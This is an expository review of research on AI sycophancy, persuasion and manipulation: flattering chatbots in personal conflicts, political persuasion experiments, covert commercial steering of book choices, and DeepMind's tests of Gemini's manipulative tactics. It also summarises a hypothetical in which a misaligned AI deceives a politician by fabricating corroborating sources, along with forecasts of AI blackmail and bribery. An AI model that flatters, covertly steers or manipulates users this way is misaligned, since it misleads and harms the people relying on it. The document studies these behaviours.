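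In a July 2026 letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison. Meng accepted that the experiments show that flattery affects people's behaviour. But in a passage quoted in the blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect ordinary social life, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically".

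In their published response, Cheng and colleagues say that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider, and paid crowd workers' judgements gave similar results. They accept that nobody yet knows whether friends would side with the writer more or less often. Friends and relatives aren't always more lenient, since many fraud victims kept their plans from their families to avoid objections.

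### Three experiments on being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, then read a reply to it. In one post, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the writer tells family at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Some participants read that sharing joyful news is natural and they weren't in the wrong, while others read that the timing was inconsiderate. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

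In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite, and to be polite in both cases.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who got the flattering answer with people who got the critical one.

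| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | 62% higher (2.04 points) | 28% lower (1.45 points) |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | 43% higher (1.53 points) | 21% lower (1.03 points) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher (1.04 points) | 10% lower (0.49 points) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. But these letters and ratings record intentions, and the study did not check whether people apologised in real life. The smaller effects in the live chat are probably a better guide to ordinary use, since people had already formed views about their own conflicts.

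Another weakness of the live chat is that nobody established who was in the wrong. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. Neither chatbot's verdict depended on what had happened, so participants couldn't learn from it whether they were at fault, just as Marta can learn nothing about the fund from an assistant that says yes to good and bad accounts alike.

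The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval. So the gap between the groups could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Two of the same researchers later tried a neutral comparison. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people used either a flattering or a neutral chatbot to think through conflicts. After one conversation, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but it suggests that criticism may account for part of the gap.

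### Why would people prefer the worse adviser?

Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the flattering model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and they rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

The study's most important finding about exploiting wants is that people rated more highly the answer that left them less willing to mend a relationship, and developers train models on ratings. People who are glad to hear they were right have no reason to complain, whereas someone whose wants are overridden by a model usually notices and may complain, as the pressured Marta would have. Cheng and colleagues collected the ratings before revealing that they had told the chatbot which side to take, so we don't know how many people would have changed their ratings afterwards.

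Ibrahim and colleagues found the same preference when people could compare chatbots. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

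People don't seem to want more and more flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an ordinary chatbot more than one with an "objective" persona (4.26 against 3.73), but didn't rate it significantly differently from two deliberately sycophantic ones. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter people about as much as people like.

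People's trust in a chatbot may also depend on how it flatters them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. So people may lose trust in a model when they recognise its flattery as fawning, but not when it agrees with everything they say.

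### Why tone and labels made no difference

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the warm answers opened with phrases like "Hey there" and the plain ones began with the verdict. Tone had no detectable effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the second experiment, people who thought an AI had written the answer trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

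A likely explanation is that neither change affected the content of the answer. In the live chats, the flattering model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages. If those messages were cooler in tone or labelled as AI, the user still wouldn't learn what the sister-in-law had been going through. Marta knew she was talking to an AI, but that didn't help her find out what was in the accounts.

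In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. When a loyal friend says "you did nothing wrong", we can attribute some of that to loyalty, but the same words from a neutral judge sound like evidence. People also seem to have trouble telling when a model is taking their side. In the live study, 7% of people who talked to the flattering model described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one.

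The result for objectivity is less certain than the results for tone and labels, because the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random. People may call an adviser objective because they have already accepted its pleasing verdict.

### Stronger opinions and greater confidence

Flattery can also affect people's politics and their opinion of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans. According to Hedrih's (2026) PsyPost article on the study, 1,083 of them took part in the first experiment, on gun control. Each talked to an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one that discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

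Flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People who had talked to a flattering chatbot were also more likely to rate themselves above average for qualities like intelligence and empathy. People saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. However, the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study.

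In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, and others agreed or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in attitudes, and validation for people's enjoyment. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found about tone. A less warm chatbot that still presented only one side might be less pleasant to use but just as misleading.

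Agreement can also get in the way of learning. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The less sycophantic one moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. A person who asks only one of these questions has no way of noticing that the chatbot would probably have affirmed the other too.

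### Can a flattering adviser still improve decisions?

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with about 1,500 Americans. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or spent a few minutes discussing the choice with a chatbot.

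The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and about 0.81 apart after a chat with the ordinary one. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive the groups further apart.

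Moving towards the other side isn't always an improvement, because some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no right answer. But in tasks with a right answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. Even if only 38% of its points went against someone's leaning, those were probably the ones that person hadn't considered.

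They also tested a chatbot instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of supporting points rose to 77%, and the benefit almost disappeared, leaving the two groups about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. This version made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, even though it seemed to reduce their errors less.

The result is less at odds with the study by Cheng and colleagues than it first appears. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot told to approve with one told to condemn. The topics also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann studied how people divide money between savings and shares, which matters to few people's self-respect, and they accept that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved.

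### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, because a single conversation can't show what happens to people who confide in a chatbot regularly. They discussed matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person's plan was questionable, so that approval might do some harm.

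By the end, the flattered group was nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, since a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

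The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt equally well understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattered group. This smaller gap accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction. Consistent with this, people in a separate experiment with 592 participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand a problem after one flattering conversation about it with a chatbot.

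Three weeks of flattery didn't make people less intellectually humble. It also didn't make them significantly more inclined to think they were better than average, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after a short conversation. The fall in social satisfaction was also exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

### Are some people easier to flatter?

In fraud research, traits such as impulsiveness only modestly predict who loses money, and in these experiments traits made even less difference. Cheng and colleagues checked age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and experience of using it. Agreeable people were generally more willing to make amends, but flattery reduced their willingness about as much as anyone else's. People who liked AI were more swayed in one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, but not in the live chat. Ibrahim and colleagues found that effects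 were no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices more if they used AI at least weekly.

The difference may arise partly because a fraud victim has to answer the scammer, believe the story and pay, and a person's traits can matter at each step. In the experiments, everyone received the same flattery and didn't have to give anything up to accept it. The wants also differ, since almost everybody would like to have been in the right but only some people are drawn to a foreign lottery.

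Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. This is plausible, but detecting differences between kinds of people takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect, and their personality test had only ten questions. A small group may also react very differently without changing the average much, like the 2% of simulated users that a model learned to single out.

The traits they tested also did not include how much each person needed reassurance, which may affect who keeps coming back. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), one user who struggled with self-esteem described getting "hooked on the false sense of validation", and others blamed loneliness. These accounts come from people who already felt addicted, so we can't use them to estimate how many lonely people use a chatbot without trouble.

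### When someone needs support

Meng's letter also warned that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic, which could matter most to vulnerable people. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice on health and relationships, found that some disliked a "yes man" that never questioned their behaviour. Others valued a chatbot that validated their feelings, often because nobody else would, and comparing a chatbot with a wise friend is of little use to people who have no such friend.

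But a model can comfort someone without approving of what they did. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, one of the critical answers about the pregnancy announcement was written as if by a close friend. It told participants they had been in the wrong this time, that they probably hadn't meant to upset anyone, and that they would handle things better next time. People who read this warm criticism were about as willing to make amends as those who read the blunt version. The friendly tone also raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity more when the answer was critical than when it was flattering.

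## Does AI persuasion work through people's wants or through information?

Almost everyone likes to hear that they were right, so a model can flatter people without knowing much about them. But people differ in many of their other wants, which is why fraudsters filled in open sheets before they made a pitch. If AI persuades people mainly by appealing to such wants, a model should be much more persuasive when it has information about its listener. In large experiments on political opinions, personal information made little difference. The models changed more minds when they made more factual claims.

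### A test on 77,000 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which of 707 positions to argue for. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

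The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. They gave some models the person's first rating and written explanation of it. They trained others on past conversations that came with these details and nine more, such as age, gender and party. In the third method, a reward model used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the three methods added more than one point.

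| Change | Effect without the change (points) | Added by the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |

The researchers tried eight prompts, and the one that told the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Two prompts based on what the listener cares about did worse than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. One used moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other used deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

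The reward model was like those used in preference training, but it predicted changes of mind instead of approval. It could have favoured promises or flattery if they had been the best way to change minds. In the open models, it favoured replies that made more factual claims, and a slightly smaller share of those claims was accurate.

When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-filled conversations may have made them more persuasive.

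Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for that version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may make false ones because it runs out of good ones.

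### Voters and champion debaters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election (described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. Of the 27 strategies the models used, supplying facts was among the best predictors of success.

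The models also tailored their arguments to each person's stated preferences, so the main experiment can't show how much the tailoring helped. But when Lin and colleagues barred the model from using facts and evidence, persuasion fell by more than half, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions*. This is better evidence than a count of claims because the researchers directly changed whether the model could use facts.

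Information may also explain why models are more persuasive than people. In a 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, a model and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz, and the model did better at both. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

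Most of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still did worse than the AI by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

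The human persuaders' own accounts are also evidence against the idea that wants matter most. They reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts.

The case for information isn't settled, though. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models were no more persuasive overall when instructed to use information than when given a plain prompt. Calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, but explicit sources and numbers were not. The newest models may already give so many facts that asking for more adds little, but this wouldn't explain why calls to action did better.

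### Why tailoring worked in other studies

Some researchers have found that tailoring helps. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages, including advertisements and political appeals, to suit people's personalities or political views, and these were more persuasive than untailored ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found the same for political advertisements matched to personality. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

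In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds of greater agreement with its side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. This often-cited figure combines the effect of having personal details with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain from personalisation.

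*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because researchers personalise in different ways. One important difference is whether they use a single message or a conversation. A single message, such as an advertisement, can be tailored only with information gathered beforehand, such as a personality profile. In a conversation, even a model without that information can respond to what the person writes. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what prior information adds to an ordinary conversation. The conversation itself had a larger effect, since GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, though some of that may come from having time to make more claims.

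How well tailoring works probably also depends on the subject. A travel company could sell the same cruise to an outgoing person as a way to meet people and to an anxious person as a holiday with no surprises. It is harder to see how personality would change which facts about rail fares someone finds convincing. Tailoring may also do more to make people like an answer than to change what they believe. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred the answers of models trained on users' preferences to those of models that weren't personalised.

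The details that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models also included little about what people wanted. Someone's age and party are much less useful to a persuader than the hopes that fraudsters recorded on their open sheets. Personal information also adds little when a want is very common. If nearly everyone wants to be right or to have more money, an appeal to that want will work about as well on one person as on another. A small effect of personalisation is therefore evidence against the idea that models must learn each person's particular wants, but not against the idea that wants matter.

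When a model argues about politics with someone who has little to gain or lose, facts seem to persuade more than appeals to wants do. A defender of the want-based account could reply that facts also satisfy a want, the want for good reasons. But the account would then predict nothing, because anything that persuades people would count as satisfying a want.

### What the political experiments leave out

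Marta asked her assistant about a plan she already liked, but in the political experiments the researchers chose the position, and the model often had to argue against what the person thought. It couldn't please people by agreeing with them or change the subject, whereas a fraudster who finds that someone has no interest in lotteries can offer them an investment instead. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and they lost nothing by changing their minds.

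Costello and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to Marta's situation in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it. Much of its persuasive effect again came from the information it gave, since it became far less able to promote conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. But people rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy, so training on those ratings would reward it for misleading them.

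The political experiments also mostly measured opinions, whereas a fraudster needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

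The AI versions that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods). Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

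Facts may be better at changing what people think, while getting people to act may depend more on finding those who already want the same thing. However, the difference between supporters and others came from an exploratory analysis, and signing a petition takes little effort. A model also doesn't exploit people by getting them to sign a petition they believe in, though a fraudster relies on the same readiness to act.

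Information and wants can also work together. In the last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p. The researchers had told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Such facts matter most to someone who would like to help children, just as the fund's returns mattered to Marta because she wanted to retire.

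### Steering someone who already wants a book

Shopping is more like Marta's case than politics is, because the customer already wants something and asks for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants learned later that they could take $1 in cash instead of the book. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a promoted book about 20% of the time.

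| How the shop promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

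The last column gives the average share of the books each person named as promoted that actually were. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

People chose promoted books about as often with a chatbot as with a search engine, unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, it praised nearly all the promoted books, but praise didn't predict which books people chose. The best predictor was whether it added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of the other books, followed by whether it described them in a perfunctory way. Promoted books also sold more when the chatbot explained why they suited the particular reader. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the researchers can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

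Personalisation may have mattered more here than in politics because readers had just said what they wanted to read. The model only had to present the promoted book as offering that. It rarely made outright false claims, and readers who wanted an impartial recommendation couldn't easily tell that they hadn't got one.

About a third of participants kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the share was similar for every way the shop promoted books. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. This roughly tests whether people still approve of their choice once they know what the speaker knew. Among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. With the search engine, it fell by about one point.

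Most people stood by their choice, perhaps because it had done them little harm. The promoted books in the chats were random picks from those that best matched the reader's request, so they were probably about as good as the rest. Real sellers don't promote products at random, and those with poor products may have the most reason to pay for promotion. A bad novel costs a few dollars, but the same flat descriptions and well-placed warnings could steer someone like Marta away from a savings account.

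### Will it pay to believe AI advisers?

Some forecasters expect far more powerful AI to persuade people of almost anything. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues against picturing such an AI as a salesman. It considers systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and have goals their developers didn't intend. In one example, such a system aims to make a busy politician believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them.

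The AI has been right about most things. When the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now, over a month, it raises doubts about the adviser. A think tank's report, messages from voters and a remark by the chief of staff seem to support those doubts, but they can all be traced back to the same AI. The politician believes the AI because trusting it has worked before, and because rivals who trust their AI will move faster than anyone who stops to check.

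Trusting an AI's recommendations without checking them can be reasonable. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes £50 worth of someone's time, and that following a bad one costs £2,000. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of the recommendations are bad. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a sensible person stops checking. The AI has satisfied their desire for good advice nearly every time, and it can exploit that desire by including a deliberate falsehood with the honest advice.

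Sceptics can use the same calculation to reply. If a bad decision would cost £200,000, checking is worthwhile even when only one recommendation in 4,000 is bad, so people have the least reason to trust blindly when the stakes are highest. The essay's answer is that the politician does think hard about the decision, but the AI has already shaped the evidence.

The essay also considers whether governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, whether people will resist beliefs that don't suit them, and whether somebody will expose the lie. On adoption, it cites the Pentagon's January 2026 announcement that Grok would join Google's AI on its network. On resistance, it argues that an AI can usually frame a claim to avoid threatening the person's existing beliefs. Its answer on exposure is more tentative. A rival AI might reveal the lie, but only if it were both motivated and able to do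 so.

Current evidence supports some of these premises. People are poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. The experiment with the books is consistent with the essay's claim that an AI can mislead people by what it emphasises, without lying.

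Other evidence favours the sceptics. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared at human speed, which suggests that present models win by supplying more material rather than through irresistible insight into people, and people can read only so much more. The effects also faded, with one falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. Corrections can also undo the persuasion if they reach people. In Costello and colleagues' study, a further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the conspiracy beliefs.

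But these experiments mostly used a single conversation with an unfamiliar model, while the essay is about an adviser with a long record of being right. An adviser whom people consult every day can repeat a claim before its effect fades. The experiments also can't show whether future systems would try to deceive anyone, because the researchers always told the model what to argue for.

### Bribery, blackmail and attachment

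In other forecasts, AI pays or threatens people, which doesn't require them to believe the AI and can work even if they see what is happening. An AI with access to someone's messages might learn what they fear or are ashamed of and blackmail them, overriding what they want. One with money could bribe them with whatever they need, which may give them exactly what they want at someone else's expense.

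Sceptics reply that in these cases the money or the secret persuades people, and that a person who had it could do the same. An AI's bribes also cost as much as a person's, and someone who wants the opposite outcome can outbid it. These are fair objections to calling such an AI a superhuman persuader, but they don't make it less dangerous. The danger depends on which accounts and private messages the AI can access and how many people it can approach at once. The persuasion experiments gave models neither money to offer nor secrets to reveal, so we can learn little about this danger from them.

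People who are attached to an AI companion may do what it asks because they love it or are afraid of losing it. Romance fraud shows how strong this motive can be, since its victims have given up far more than a signature or part of a £1 bonus. But those victims thought their partner was human, and people who know their companion is a machine may be less willing to make sacrifices for it. By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people were willing to take personal problems to a flattering chatbot, but it never asked them for anything.

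## How can the exploitation of wants be measured?

Researchers can look for exploitation in how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or in how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these measures propensity and efficacy, and tested Gemini 3 Pro on both in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

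### Inside the DeepMind experiments

In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, then divided the money again. The researchers had secretly told Gemini which fund to promote. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, they mentioned no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

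A control group turned over information cards instead of talking to Gemini. The cards also favoured one fund, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds beyond reading slanted material, not how Gemini compares with balanced advice.

Only large changes of belief counted. People who started out against the promoted option had to cross the midpoint (a "flip"). People who already favoured it had to move at least half of the remaining distance, for example from putting 60% of their money in the risky fund to putting in 80%. Participants could then back their views with what they believed was a small amount of real money. They could stake a £1 bonus on their chosen split between the funds, give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement, or donate to a campaign group that shared their view.

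The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| | Cards | Gemini, non-explicit steering | Gemini, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
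| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the largest effect in finance, partly because the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions, strengthened few people's beliefs. The health cards, which looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, worked much better and left Gemini less to add. Participants also found Gemini repetitive on health and rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in the other two subjects. The researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information they had supplied. A model without that caution might be more persuasive, so the result doesn't show that people are hard to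 manipulate about their health.

Results also differed by country on every measure. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in only five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to donate or spend money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that test results from one region may not hold in another. However, the comparisons seem to combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards. Indian participants may be more willing to donate or buy a supplement whatever they have just read, so these results can't show that Gemini influences them more.

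### Why more manipulation didn't mean more persuasion

To measure propensity, the researchers had an AI judge check Gemini's messages in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of people
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

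The judge found at least one of these in 30.3% of messages under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions of Gemini did about equally well at changing people's views on policy and getting them to donate.

One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. But Gemini may have used appeals to fear and guilt only once someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of them may be due to chance.

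Ordinary argument may also have caused most of the persuasion. Both versions could give one-sided reasons and facts, the things that changed opinions in the large political experiments, and a few appeals to guilt may add little to their effect.

The count of tactics is unreliable. The judge was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched people's verdicts on only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of those harder cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if manipulative tactics matter a good deal, a count this noisy would predict their effects badly.

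Explicit steering worked better in three of the 12 comparisons across the three subjects. Those three comparisons were about beliefs in finance or health, where the researchers didn't count tactics. The findings therefore show only that we can't infer how much a model changes people from how often it appears to manipulate them, not that manipulation is useless.

### What the eight tactics leave out

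Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Marta reasoned well enough, and the list of tactics doesn't include telling her that the returns were strong or that she had done her homework. The closest tactic is false promises, which includes tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to materialise. The judge might have flagged a promise of early retirement, but it would not have flagged the flattery.

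The measure of efficacy would also be hard to apply to Marta. In the experiments, Gemini always promoted an option that the researchers had chosen, while her assistant supported whichever option she favored. If she had already decided to put everything into the fund, no answer could have strengthened her belief, and the measure would have recorded no effect. But she lost her savings because her assistant didn't warn her. To measure the effect of that omission, researchers need to compare her with someone whose adviser gave the warning.

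Asking people whether a model manipulated them isn't enough to measure exploitation. In the policy experiments, participants rated the explicitly steered Gemini about as helpful as the other version (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5). Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed faked authority and commercial bias, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few preferred a manipulative answer because it was comforting or convenient. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but the results suggest that self-reports will miss the tactics that people enjoy.

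### Testing models without people

Benchmarks are standard sets of test cases that researchers can run on any model, usually with another AI judging the answers. One benchmark, DarkBench, gives models single prompts and checks their answers for behaviours such as sycophancy, brand bias and attempts to keep the user talking. It is quick and repeatable, but Shi and colleagues object that it doesn't measure whether users notice these behaviours or how they interpret them.

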